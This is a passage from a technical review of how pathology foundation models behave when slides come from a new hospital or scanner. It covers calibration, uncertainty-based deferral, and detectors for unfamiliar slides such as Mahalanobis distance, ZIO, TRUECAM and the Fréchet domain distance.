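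There are three separate questions: whether the features differ by hospital, whether accuracy falls when the hospital changes, and whether the uncertainty score reveals the errors. Grisi and colleagues mainly address the first. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, measured accuracy and calibration when classifiers moved between hospitals. Two studies tested whether uncertainty identifies errors. Tchokponhoue, Idri and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning*, tested an ensemble built on five encoders, and Hasan, Yeafi and Islam (2026), in *TAP-Path*, tested a compressed version of Virchow2.

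| Study | Do the features differ by hospital? | Does accuracy fall? | Does uncertainty reveal the errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grisi and colleagues | Tested on 20 tile encoders and 4 slide encoders | Tested mainly where the hospital predicts the diagnosis | Not tested |
| Koyun | Not tested directly | Tested on 20 pairs of hospitals | Calibration only |
| Tchokponhoue and colleagues | Not tested | Tested between two collections that share hospitals | Tested on whole slides |
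| Hasan and colleagues | Not tested | Tested on two cancers from CPTAC | Tested on 433 outside slides |

### Hospital information in the features

In 2024, Kömen and colleagues predicted the medical centre from current encoders' features with high accuracy. A year later, de Jong and colleagues found that the similarity between tiles' features can depend more on the centre than on the tissue. They summarised this in a Robustness Index, which Kömen and colleagues later made the central measure of PathoROB, a public benchmark.

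The index is based on each tile's nearest neighbours, the tiles with the most similar features. Some neighbours share the tile's diagnosis but come from another hospital, while others share its hospital but have another diagnosis. The index is the number in the first group divided by the total in both groups. On lymph-node tiles from the two CAMELYON16 hospitals, Grisi and colleagues obtained 0.81 for Virchow2, 0.11 for UNI and 0.01 for Phikon. However, more than half of the tiles had neither kind of neighbour among their nearest 11, so they did not affect the result, and the tiles left out varied by encoder.

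Grisi and colleagues therefore propose a margin that exists for every tile:

margin = (d_hospital − d_diagnosis) / (d_hospital + d_diagnosis)

Here d_diagnosis is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the same diagnosis from the other hospital, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest tiles with the other diagnosis from the same hospital. Both averages exclude tiles from the same slide. A margin of 0.20 means that d_hospital is 1.5 times d_diagnosis, so diagnosis shapes the features more than hospital does. At −0.44, d_diagnosis is about 2.6 times d_hospital, so hospital has the larger effect.

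The results for some of the encoders on 20,400 tiles were:

| Encoder | Slides used in pretraining | Balanced accuracy at naming the hospital | Median margin | Tiles with a margin of zero or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 95.7% | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 21,400 | 95.4% | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | About 177,000 | 92.7% | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 97.7% | 0.11 | 35.4% |
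| UNI2-h | Over 350,000 | 98.6% | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 99.0% | 0.01 | 47.0% |
| UNI | 100,000 | 99.9% | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 100% | −0.20 | 90.5% |
| Hibou-L | Over 1 million | 100% | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B | None (everyday photographs) | 91.2% | 0.05 | 34.5% |

A nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from every encoder's features with at least 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The same method distinguished tumour from normal tissue with 93–99% accuracy for the pathology encoders. Nearly all of them therefore represent the tissue well, and they differ mainly in how strongly their features reflect the hospital relative to the tissue.

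Pretraining on more slides did not reliably improve the margin. Hibou-L had the worst margin despite being trained on a million slides, while CONCH tied for the best with 21,400. DINOv2-B, which was trained on everyday photographs, had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. The number of contributing hospitals doesn't seem to determine the margin either. Midnight-12k and Phikon were both trained on TCGA, which has slides from many sites, but had very different margins. The encoders also differ in size and training method, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of the slides.

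The margins were higher on two other sets of tiles. Medians ranged from −0.01 to 0.40 for four cancer types from four TCGA centres, and from 0.11 to 0.58 for oesophageal tissue. But the average margin in the worst tenth of tiles was negative for every encoder on all three sets. Grisi and colleagues also tested four encoders that produce one list of features for a whole slide. On 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, only one of the four had a positive median for benign tissue against cancer. None did when the labels were six grade groups, although the biopsies also differed between the two tests. It may therefore be harder to set a cut-off for a fine distinction such as grade than for detecting cancer.

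"Hospital" in these results covers staining, scanner and everything else that differed between the centres. Koyun cites a 2026 comparison of 14 encoders under scanner shift by Thiringer and colleagues. Its title states that such shifts "undermine the robustness of pathology foundation models". Distillation, which trains a smaller encoder to imitate a larger one, may help somewhat. Filiot and colleagues found that it can make features less sensitive to stain and scanner. In Grisi and colleagues' test, Filiot's distilled encoder, H0-mini, had a median margin of 0.17, compared with 0.05 for the encoder it imitates.

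### Accuracy when the hospital changes

To test whether hospital information does harm, Grisi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the features while strengthening the link between hospital and diagnosis in the training tiles, from no link to one where the hospital fully predicted the diagnosis. The test tiles always had an equal mix, so any use of the hospital as a shortcut would lower accuracy. Encoders with higher margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across the three sets of tiles. On the prostate slides, the four encoders' average losses ranged from 6.5% to 24.5% of their accuracy above chance as the link strengthened. At hospitals absent from training, the correlations for the tile encoders were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, because a classifier can also fail there for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

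Koyun's experiment removed the shortcut altogether. It used 20,000 tiles from each of the five CAMELYON17 hospitals, half of them tumour, and trained a classifier on one hospital and tested it on another, for all 20 ordered pairs. When the classifiers were trained on all the labels, the average AUROC for finding tumour at the other hospital ranged across models from 0.885 for CLIP, which learned from general web images and captions, to 0.996 for Virchow2. If the scores for tumour and normal tiles follow bell curves of equal width, those values correspond to accuracies of at most about 80% and 97%.

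This is far better than in Jaeger and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy at an unfamiliar CAMELYON17 hospital fell to 73.9%. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but the best encoders seem to have removed most of the loss on this task. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of tiles, because each hospital contributed only about ten slides and most of its tumour tiles came from two or three of them. An unusual tumour on one slide could change the result considerably.

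A foundation model's features can differ sharply between hospitals without much loss of accuracy. A simple classifier could identify the hospital from UNI's features 99.9% of the time, yet in Koyun's tests, tumour classifiers built on UNI had an average AUROC of 0.994 at other hospitals. That average included classifiers trained on as few as 140 tiles. When all the training tiles come from one hospital, the hospital's signature doesn't help the classifier identify tumour. A laboratory that trains on several hospitals can make the signature less useful as a shortcut by balancing diagnoses within each hospital, even with its current encoder.

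### Probabilities that shift while the ranking holds

A high AUROC for tumour still leaves the cut-off unprotected. Suppose the small classifier computes a logit as a weighted sum of the features, and a new hospital's stain moves every tile's features by the same amount. Every logit then changes by the same amount too, say +1. Tumour tiles keep their lead over normal ones, so the AUROC for tumour does not change. The uncertainty scores do:

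| Tile | Logit before and after | Tumour probability before and after | Result with an uncertainty cut-off of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correctly classified | −3 → −2 | 0.05 → 0.12 | Accepted before, now deferred |
| Normal, wrongly called tumour | 1.5 → 2.5 | 0.82 → 0.92 | Deferred before, now accepted |

The rule now defers a right answer and releases a false alarm. A shift of −1 would be worse, because the rule would then release some missed tumours. Uncertainty scores here rise for one diagnosis and fall for the other, whereas in the drift described earlier they all moved in the same direction. The share of slides deferred might therefore hardly change, and a laboratory that watched only that share could miss the problem.

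Koyun's results are compatible with such a shift. Average AUROC hardly varied between hospitals, with a standard deviation of 0.008 whether grouped by training or test hospital. Calibration error varied more, and its standard deviation was about twice as large across test hospitals (0.043) as across training hospitals (0.020). Hernandez and colleagues' breast-slide classifiers give a more direct reason for caution, because they also used foundation-model features and their fixed cut-off failed at a second hospital.

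Koyun also tested temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant, here chosen on labelled tiles from the training hospital. It made calibration at the other hospital worse in 16% of the tests. Division cannot undo a shift that adds the same amount to every logit. With two categories, it also leaves the ranking of tiles by confidence unchanged, so it cannot improve the choice of which tiles to defer.

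More training labels usually improved calibration at the other hospital. The calibration error fell by 0.149 on average between the smallest and largest training sets, and it tended to rise in only 10 of 160 combinations of encoder and hospital pair. Eight of those ten involved CLIP, the encoder whose classifiers transferred worst.

More labels worsened calibration, however, when Koyun changed the task as well as the source. Classifiers trained to distinguish two kinds of colorectal polyp were, as expected, little better than guessing at finding tumour in lymph nodes. With more polyp labels, their calibration error on the lymph nodes rose from about 0.23 to between 0.44 and 0.49 for four of the large encoders. The classifiers had become more confident without becoming more accurate. Across both kinds of test, more labels worsened calibration in 35 of the 40 combinations with a transfer AUROC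 below 0.85, but in only 3 of the 152 above it. Koyun presents this as an association in these experiments, not a general threshold.

Comparisons of calibration between encoders deserve less trust, because they depend heavily on the small classifier. On three datasets, Koyun varied how strongly training penalised large weights. The ranking of encoders by AUROC stayed much the same (average rank correlation 0.82), but the ranking by calibration error was almost unrelated between settings (0.02). In the main experiments on familiar data, the classifiers were underconfident in 252 of 288 cases, which Koyun attributes largely to the penalty. A laboratory that set a 90% confidence cut-off on an underconfident classifier would defer more slides than it needed to.

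*PRISM* does not test deferral, so it does not show whether errors at a new hospital would have higher uncertainty than correct answers.

### Whether five encoders reveal more errors than one

Tchokponhoue and colleagues tested this with DICE, an ensemble whose members use different encoders: Virchow2, UNI2-h, H-optimus-1, CONCHv1.5 and Hibou-L. For each encoder, a small network learns how much weight to give each tile, combines the tile features and predicts the slide's diagnosis. The ensemble averages the five predictions and uses predictive entropy as its uncertainty score. Because the encoders were trained on different slides with different methods, their errors should overlap less than those of five networks that differ only in their random starting weights.

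The five classifiers also learn from one another. During training, each pays a penalty when its probabilities differ from those of the other four, a method called deep mutual learning. Tchokponhoue and colleagues prove that for K classifiers and a total penalty L,

mutual information ≤ (K − 1) / K² × L

With five classifiers, the mutual information on a slide is at most 0.16 times the penalty on that slide. Tchokponhoue and colleagues describe this as controlling epistemic uncertainty, but the proof only limits how much the classifiers disagree. Training them to agree could remove the disagreement that would have warned of an unfamiliar stain, without making their predictions on it more reliable. The researchers acknowledge that too much alignment may harm the uncertainty estimates. They tested one version with only the penalty above and another that also pushed the five lists of slide features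 closer together.

The first test used PANDA, a collection of prostate biopsies from Karolinska and Radboud that the classifiers sorted into six grades. As the rule deferred more of the most uncertain slides, the error rate among the rest fell steadily. The fully aligned version had the lowest error rate at every share deferred, even when no slides were deferred, so part of its lead came from better classification. Its uncertainty separated wrong answers from right ones with a Cliff's delta of 0.65. This measure equals 2 × AUROC − 1, so the AUROC for detecting errors was about 0.83. Both hospitals supplied training and test slides, so the test covered only familiar hospitals.

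In a harder test, Tchokponhoue and colleagues trained on CAMELYON16 and tested on CAMELYON17. The less aligned version of their ensemble did best, with a delta of 0.66, again an AUROC of about 0.83, and beat both Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary deep ensemble. They conclude that the uncertainty of a single model may not suffice under such a shift, while their ensemble still detects likely errors. "Single model" here means a single encoder, since the ordinary ensemble also had five members, all built on the same features. The result fits the earlier argument that an ensemble needs members that use different cues.

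This is weaker evidence about new hospitals than it first appears. Two of CAMELYON17's five hospitals also supplied CAMELYON16, and pooling their slides with those from the three new hospitals may have inflated the AUROC for detecting errors. In the reverse test, with training on CAMELYON17 and testing on CAMELYON16, the DICE versions again did best, but every test hospital had also supplied training slides. Separate results for each of the three new hospitals would be far more informative.

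It is also unclear what caused the improvement. Tchokponhoue and colleagues averaged five separately trained classifiers, one per encoder, but left this ensemble out of the uncertainty tests. Its probabilities were about as good as those of the less aligned DICE version across the three datasets, with slightly better log-likelihood on two and worse on the third. Using different encoders may therefore account for most of the benefit, with mutual learning adding little. If so, a laboratory could get much of the gain by training the classifiers separately. It would still have to run five encoders, which took 345 seconds per slide in their setup, compared with 153 for Virchow2 alone.

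They also fixed a cut-off in advance, choosing the one that gave the best F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on validation slides. On CAMELYON17, every method improved on the validation slides, but only the two DICE versions kept a gain on the test slides. The same five hospitals supplied both sets, so the other methods' cut-offs failed without any change of hospital. The mix of cases may have differed, though, because the test set included every patient with an outlined tumour. F1 does not measure how many slides each rule deferred, so it is hard to say how much extra work the successful cut-offs would create for pathologists.

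### A single encoder on outside slides

Hasan and colleagues report a more favourable result for one encoder. They removed a quarter of Virchow2's layers, discarded 30% of the image patches partway through the rest, and trained a classifier for 32 cancer types on TCGA. Its uncertainty score was 1 minus the largest softmax probability. They then applied the system unchanged to 433 CPTAC slides of kidney and uterine cancer:

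| Measure | TCGA test images | CPTAC slides |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error (ECE) | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| AUROC for errors | 0.905 | 0.897 |

On the TCGA images, accepting only the most confident 60% of predictions gave about 99.2% accuracy. Compression does not seem to have damaged the uncertainty score, since the full Virchow2 had an AUROC of 0.892 for detecting errors on the same images.

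The higher accuracy on CPTAC doesn't mean that the outside slides were easy, because the TCGA average includes several cancers that the classifier often confused, while CPTAC supplied only two types. For the kidney cancer, the classifier's F1 score on TCGA was 0.963, which requires recognising at least 93% of the cases. On CPTAC it recognised 87.4%. Accuracy for this cancer therefore seems to have fallen by at least five percentage points, although the overall ability to rank errors held up.

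That ranking is based on only about 38 errors. The published spread of 0.009 measures variation across three training runs on the same slides, but if we roughly allow for the small number of errors, the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.83 to 0.96. If the AUROC is 0.897 and the bell-curve assumption from the lymph-node studies holds, deferring the most uncertain fifth of the CPTAC slides would lower the error rate from 8.8% to about 2.6%. A cut-off fixed on TCGA might defer more or less than a fifth of the slides, and the published risk-coverage curves cannot show how many.

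## Detecting unfamiliar slides without relying on the model's confidence

A cut-off on the classifier's probabilities misses any unfamiliar slide that the classifier labels confidently. Some detectors instead compare the slide, or the features a network extracts from it, with the training slides. They don't use the classifier's confidence, so they can flag a slide that it labels with 99% confidence. But recognising unfamiliar slides is still a different task from finding errors.

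### Distance from the training slides

The Mahalanobis distance compares a tile's features with the average features of each category. It treats a difference as large if the training tiles rarely differ by that much. Let h be the new tile's list of features and μ_c the average for category c. The covariance matrix Σ records how much each feature varies within the categories and which features vary together. The score is

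M(x) = min over c of √[(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)]

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1 in the training tiles. A tile that differs from the nearest average by 2 on the first feature scores 2, while one that differs by 0.5 on the second scores 5. If the second feature varies with the stain, a modest change in colour is enough to make a tile look very unfamiliar. If the training tiles had come from several laboratories, that feature's standard deviation might have been 0.5, and the same tile would score 1. The score therefore depends as much on how varied the training slides were as on the new slide.

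A laboratory needs training tiles with known categories to compute the averages and the matrix, but it can discard the tiles afterwards. With 768 features, the matrix takes up about 2 MB, and the laboratory cannot invert it without some adjustment if it has fewer than 768 training examples.

Graf, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance*, used this score to look for signs of drug damage in mouse livers. They trained a network to outline healthy tissue and several common kinds of damage, then tested whether the distance would reveal dying single cells and staining or processing artefacts, both of which were absent from training. Typical distances differed greatly between healthy and damaged tissue, so they set a separate cut-off for each category.

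A single cut-off for healthy and necrotic tissue could flag much of a well-known lesion as unfamiliar. Suppose 900 of 1,000 familiar regions are healthy and 100 are necrotic, and necrosis varies much more in appearance. A cut-off that accepts 95% of all regions flags 50, and if all 50 are necrotic, half of the necrotic regions are wrongly flagged. Separate cut-offs that each accept 95% of one tissue type would flag about 5 necrotic regions.

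The system mistook 0.16% of damaged tissue for healthy tissue and 0.35% of healthy tissue for damaged. These rates do not count confusion between different kinds of damage. By a stricter measure, it correctly marked 89.4% of the new findings as unknown. The healthy tissue with the most unusual scores included liver cells with little stored sugar and compressed cells at the edge of the tissue. Neither is a lesion, so the distance reflected real differences that did not matter for the diagnosis.

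A nearest-neighbour detector scores a new tile by its distance to the k-th closest training tile, rather than to category averages, so it can work with training data of any shape and needs no diagnoses. It does need to store the features of every training tile and search them for each new tile. A million tiles with 768 features each take up about 3 GB. Graf and colleagues ruled the method out for their pixel-by-pixel analysis because it needed too much memory. Vendors may also be unwilling to ship features computed from patients' slides, and a locked commercial product may not give the hospital access to the new tile's features.

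### Reconstruction and diffusion error

Reconstruction detectors work on the image itself. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each training tile into a short code and rebuilds the tile from it. The score is the average squared difference between the N pixel values of the original, xᵢ, and those of the rebuilt version, x̂ᵢ:

r(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

A network trained only to reconstruct images of lymph nodes should do so poorly for tissue with a different structure. Diffusion detectors use a similar idea. They add noise to a tile, remove it with a network trained on familiar tiles, and measure how far the result is from the original. Both methods need a second network besides the classifier and a large set of training images, but the images don't need diagnoses.

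Graf and colleagues write that these networks can be hard to train, are slow to run, and sometimes rebuild unfamiliar patterns too well, which lowers the score when it should be high. A plain region such as fat may also be easy to rebuild even if the network has never seen it. Because the score compares colours directly, a harmless change of stain can raise it unless the training images included similar colours.

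### Nine detectors on unseen classes and on errors

Oh and colleagues tested nine single-network detectors and ensembles of four networks on breast tiles with eight tissue types and colorectal tiles with nine. In the first task, they withheld two breast types or three colorectal types from training and measured how well each detector separated the withheld types from the familiar ones. In the second, they digitally corrupted familiar tiles to imitate scanning faults, blur, colour changes and artefacts, and measured how well each detector separated the classifier's errors on those tiles from its correct answers.

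The results below are for breast tiles and a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs. The last column shows the AUROC, calculated with the earlier formula from the prediction rejection ratio that Oh and colleagues reported.

| Detector | What it measures | Needs training data? | AUROC for unseen classes | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | Features in directions the training tiles rarely use, combined with the raw scores | Yes | 0.790 | 0.607 |
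| Mahalanobis | Distance to the nearest category average | Yes | 0.774 | 0.591 |
| ReAct with energy | Raw scores, after capping unusually large features | Yes | 0.739 | 0.657 |
| Maximum logit | Largest raw score | No | 0.737 | 0.672 |
| Generalised entropy | Spread of the probabilities | No | 0.736 | 0.679 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the k-th closest training tile | Yes | 0.722 | 0.613 |
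| Softmax confidence | Largest probability | No | 0.686 | 0.709 |
| KL matching | Difference from each category's usual probabilities | Yes | 0.683 | 0.675 |
| GradNorm | Size of the gradients computed from the probabilities | No | 0.673 | 0.664 |
| Ensemble, entropy | Uncertainty of the average prediction | No | 0.751 | 0.725 |
| Ensemble, mutual information | Disagreement among the networks | No | 0.760 | 0.667 |

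Among the nine single-network detectors, ViM and Mahalanobis distance were the best two at recognising unseen classes and the worst two at finding errors. Softmax confidence was the best at finding errors but only seventh at recognising unseen classes. The pattern extended beyond this network. Across both tissue datasets, two networks and five choices of starting weights, the two tasks had different best single-network detectors in at least 17 of 20 combinations. Some of those wins were narrow, and in a few cases ViM or nearest neighbours was best at both.

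Oh and colleagues suggest that the features hold more of the information needed to recognise a new class, while errors are easier to detect close to the network's output. This makes sense because many errors occur near the boundary between two categories. A colour change can move a tile far from the training data without moving it closer to that boundary, and an ambiguous tile may lie near the boundary even though it looks entirely ordinary.

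They propose using ViM for unseen classes and softmax confidence for errors, and judge the pair at least as good as an ensemble. In the table, ViM beats the ensemble's entropy on unseen classes (0.790 against 0.751), and confidence is slightly worse than entropy on errors (0.709 against 0.725). These are good results for running one network instead of four. However, a laboratory using the pair would have to set two cut-offs. If each accepted 95% of familiar slides, the two together would defer between 5% and 10% of them, depending on how often they flagged the same slide.

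Distance detectors also depend heavily on the network that supplies the features. On breast tiles, ViM detected unseen classes with an AUROC of 0.486, slightly worse than guessing, when it used features from a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights. The AUROC was 0.864 when the same architecture was pretrained on pathology tiles with SwAV. The ImageNet network classified only 44% of familiar tiles correctly, so its features may have been too poor for the distances between them to be informative.

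No detector was best throughout, and later work suggests the same. *StaDis*, a 2025 detector that measures how stable a prediction is under small disturbances, came first in 23 of 38 pathology experiments and second in 10. It finished third or lower in the other five, even though its developers chose the experiments.

Oh and colleagues did not test a real change of hospital. The held-out classes came from the same collections as the training tiles, so differences between collections did not confound the test of unseen diagnoses. The researchers also did not measure whether ViM or Mahalanobis distance would flag a corrupted tile that the classifier got right. A laboratory therefore cannot tell from this benchmark how many correct answers a distance cut-off would defer after a change of stain.

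### Image and text prototypes

ZIO, the detector introduced in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* in August 2026, needs far less training data. It uses foundation models trained on images paired with text, which place a slide and a description of it near each other in one list of features. For each familiar diagnosis, ZIO builds a prototype, a single list of features that stands for the whole category:

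1. The text encoder turns phrases such as "the pathology image shows lung adenocarcinoma" into features. ZIO averages them over several templates and synonyms.
2. The image encoder does the same for one example slide.
3. ZIO averages the two lists with equal weight and rescales the result to length 1.

The score for a new slide is its highest similarity to any prototype, so a low score means the slide resembles none of the familiar diagnoses. ZIO can run on TITAN, which encodes a whole slide at once, or on CONCH, which encodes tiles. With CONCH, it uses only the ten tiles that best match each diagnosis, because most of a slide may show other tissue.

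The researchers tested ZIO on over 14,700 slides from five large collections and compared it with 40 other detectors. With TITAN, the AUROCs were:

| What changed | Familiar slides | Unfamiliar slides | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ and diagnosis | Two lung cancers, CPTAC | Tumours of other organs, 12 sets | 0.94–0.99 |
| Diagnosis and collection | The same two cancers, TCGA | Lung tissue without cancer, two sets | 0.97–0.98 |
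| Diagnosis and collection | The same two cancers, TCGA | Rare lung cancers | 0.87 |
| Diagnosis only | Seven rare brain tumours | Other brain tumours, same collection | 0.93–0.97 |
| Type of stain | Lung cancers stained with H&E | Slides stained for specific proteins | Above 0.99 |
| Type of stain and organ | Slides stained for specific proteins | Brain tumours stained with H&E | Above 0.99 |
| Collection only | Two lung cancers, CPTAC | The same two cancers elsewhere | Not reported |

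The results on unseen diagnoses are strong. A cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar lung cancers would also have accepted 19% of CPTAC's pancreatic tumours with ZIO, 51% with Mahalanobis distance and 79% with softmax confidence. The brain-tumour test is especially convincing because all the slides came from one collection and the researchers used a single example slide for each familiar type. The AUROCs in that test were lower with CONCH (0.75 to 0.89), perhaps because single tiles show too little of the surrounding tissue.

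The lead over the other 40 detectors is harder to interpret. All the methods started from the same foundation-model features, but for the competitors, the researchers first passed those features through a ResNet-18 classifier, because most of those methods were designed for such networks. This step may have discarded useful information. On CPTAC's pancreatic tumours, a text-free image prototype made from one slide per diagnosis reached an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 for Mahalanobis distance using a classifier trained on 1,293 slides. Applying Mahalanobis distance directly to the foundation model's features would have been a fairer comparison.

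The staining results are weak evidence of how well the method would work at a new hospital. Protein stains use antibodies to colour one chosen molecule, so the slides look nothing like H&E, while H&E slides from two laboratories differ far less. Oh and colleagues had already criticised tests of this kind as too easy. One result does show the risk of relying on text alone. With protein-stained slides as the familiar group and the large collection of brain tumours as the unfamiliar one, the text prototypes had an AUROC of 0.15, meaning that slides with the wrong stain usually scored as more familiar. Adding the image prototypes fixed this.

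The researchers also claim strong generalisation across cohorts, because ZIO had an AUROC of about 0.95 on breast cancers from three different collections. But breast cancer was an unseen diagnosis in all three, so flagging it was always correct. A test of hospital shift would apply prototypes from CPTAC lung cancers to the same types of lung cancer in TCGA or in the US screening trial PLCO. The 14,700 slides included both sets, but the results omit this comparison. Some indirect evidence suggests that the collection has little effect on ZIO. For pancreatic cancer, its AUROC was 0.966 on CPTAC slides and 0.972 on TCGA slides, a smaller rise than the one described earlier for Mahalanobis distance. However, the AUROC could not have risen much from 0.966, since its maximum is 1.

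One reason to want the direct test is a 2025 comparison of foundation-model and reconstruction-based detectors by Pocevičiūtė, Ding and colleagues. According to the ZIO paper, the comparison showed that existing methods do not generalise well to outside cohorts.

### TRUECAM: combining three safeguards

TRUECAM, the system described in *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis*, combines a check for out-of-scope slides with tile filtering and conformal prediction. It distinguishes the same two lung cancers as Dolezal and colleagues' classifier and uses the same TCGA and CPTAC slides. Its main version works as follows:

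1. Train a spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), the distance-aware network described earlier, on tiles from TCGA.
2. Sort the training tiles into three groups by their features. One group contains mostly adenocarcinoma and another mostly squamous cell carcinoma, while neither cancer dominates the third. Discard the third group, which holds two-thirds of the tiles, and train again on the rest.
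3. For a new patient, discard the tiles that fall into the ambiguous group. Compute an out-of-scope score from the others and defer the patient if it is too high.
4. Otherwise, use conformal prediction to return one diagnosis or both. If both remain possible, defer the patient.

Filtering tiles raised patient-level accuracy by about 3% on TCGA and 8% on CPTAC before the system deferred any patients. Discarding the same number of tiles at random lowered accuracy. This makes it more likely that some of the improvement in Dolezal and colleagues' study came from removing uninformative tiles rather than from deferring patients. With the error limit at 5%, the complete system misclassified fewer than 4 of the TCGA test patients and deferred about 15. An ordinary network without these safeguards misclassified 14.

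The researchers tested the out-of-scope check on tumours of the bladder, adrenal gland, eye and uterus from 631 TCGA patients. About two-thirds had bladder cancer, which can closely resemble poorly differentiated lung cancer. The full system separated these patients from lung cancer patients with an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.898 for SNGP without the tile filter, 0.884 for Monte Carlo dropout and 0.876 for an ordinary network.

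That best score, 1 minus the average of the largest softmax probabilities, was still a measure of confidence. It outperformed the uncertainty from the Gaussian process, which reflects distance from the training data. With foundation models, the distance-based uncertainty did better, with an AUROC of 0.967 for UNI and 0.984 for CONCH, compared with 0.882 and 0.750 for the confidence-based score. The researchers suggest that richer features make distances between slides more meaningful, which fits Oh and colleagues' results with weak and strong ResNets.

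Despite its high AUROC, the main version of the filter had to reject 39% of the lung cancer patients to catch 99% of the out-of-scope patients. Without the filter, in a population where half the patients had other tumours, the prediction sets contained the correct diagnosis only 47.8% of the time, against a target of 95%. This is close to the expected 47.5%, since the sets should be right for 95% of the lung cancer patients and cannot be right for the other half.

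TRUECAM has another safeguard for foreign slides that it fails to detect. It widens the prediction sets to allow for them, so it returns both types of lung cancer more often as the share of other tumours rises. A set with both types is still wrong for a bladder tumour, but it sends the slide to a pathologist. The wider sets also leave more patients with lung cancer without a single diagnosis from the model.

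All of these foreign tumours came from TCGA, like the training slides, so the tests cover only unseen diagnoses. To study a change of source, the researchers applied the TCGA-trained network to CPTAC and excluded the patients with the highest out-of-scope scores. Accuracy improved among the remaining patients, and stricter cut-offs improved it further. The researchers call this distribution shift control, but in the main version the excluded patients were those with the least confident predictions. Excluding them should raise accuracy even if both collections had come from one laboratory. The result supports using confidence to reduce errors, but it does not show that the system detected CPTAC slides as foreign. The researchers did not test the foundation-model versions on a change of source, because they trained and tested a separate classifier within each collection.

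The published version, which appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in June 2026, added slides from Queen Mary Hospital in Hong Kong. These should be a better test because they are routine cases from a hospital outside the American collections. Vanderbilt Health says in its announcement that TRUECAM's error rates reliably met their targets overall, but it gives no separate accuracy, deferral rate or number of patients for Hong Kong, and the overall result does not show how the system performed there.

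### Testing a batch instead of a slide

A change too small to see in one slide can be obvious in fifty. Suppose a new hospital raises the average of some score by 0.02, while the scores of individual slides have a standard deviation of 0.05. For bell curves of equal width, the chance that a new slide scores higher than a familiar one is

AUROC = Φ(0.02 / (0.05 × √2)) = 0.61

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No cut-off on single slides would separate the two hospitals well. The average of 50 slides, however, has a standard error of only 0.05 / √50 = 0.0071, so the shift of 0.02 moves it by 2.8 standard errors. An alarm set at two standard errors in either direction would detect the change about 80% of the time, and would go off by chance for about 5% of batches from the familiar hospital.

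This is why Olsson and colleagues could detect a new scanner or laboratory from 10 to 49 prostate biopsies, although flagging individual biopsies missed too many errors. The calculation assumes that the slides are independent. Fifty slides from ten patients would give a much less certain average than fifty independent slides.

A batch test can also use many features at once. Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology*, proposed the Fréchet domain distance for this purpose. Their classifier, CLAM, gives every tile of a slide an attention score, which determines how much the tile contributes to the diagnosis. They averaged the features of the 64 tiles with the highest attention to get one list per slide. Then they computed the mean μ and covariance matrix C of these lists for a familiar batch and a new one:

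FDD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². If the mean moves from 0 to 0.3 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.4, the distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25. The distance therefore reflects changes in the variety of slides as well as in their average appearance. Computing it requires no diagnoses for the new batch.

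The researchers trained ten versions of CLAM to find breast cancer in lymph nodes from the Dutch CAMELYON hospitals. They tested all ten on 302 slides from a Swedish hospital and on four overlapping subsets of those slides: sentinel nodes, nodes from wider surgery in the armpit, ductal cancers and lobular cancers. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives at one fixed classification threshold. The coefficient fell most for the armpit nodes, followed by the lobular cancers.

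The full Swedish set shows that ranking can improve while performance at a fixed threshold gets worse. The average AUROC for finding cancer was slightly higher than on the Dutch test slides, at 0.89 against 0.87, but performance at the fixed threshold was worse.

The researchers then checked how closely several measures of shift followed the fall in performance:

| Measure of shift between batches | Average correlation with the fall in performance | Standard deviation across ten models |
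|---|---|---|
| Fréchet distance, 64 highest-attention tiles | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Fréchet distance, all tiles averaged | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Representation shift, 64 highest-attention tiles | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Change in ensemble entropy | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Change in softmax confidence | −0.29 | 0.46 |

Representation shift is another way to compare two sets of features. Choosing tiles by attention helped, presumably because most of a lymph-node slide is irrelevant to the diagnosis, so changes there need not affect accuracy. The change in confidence was no use as a warning, because its correlation was negative on average and varied widely between models.

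The figure of 0.70 is encouraging but rests on little evidence. Each correlation covers only five groups of slides, which overlap and come from one hospital. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues also tried different numbers of tiles on these same groups to find that 64 worked best, so 0.70 is probably somewhat optimistic.

Batch size may have helped too. Two batches from the same hospital differ slightly by chance, which adds to the distance in inverse proportion to the number of slides. Chance would add about three times as much distance for the 68 lobular slides as for the 207 ductal ones, and the lobular slides were also harder to classify. A laboratory can guard against this by repeatedly drawing batches the same size as the new one from its own past slides and recording how large the distance usually gets. Only a new batch whose distance is well above that range should count as a warning.

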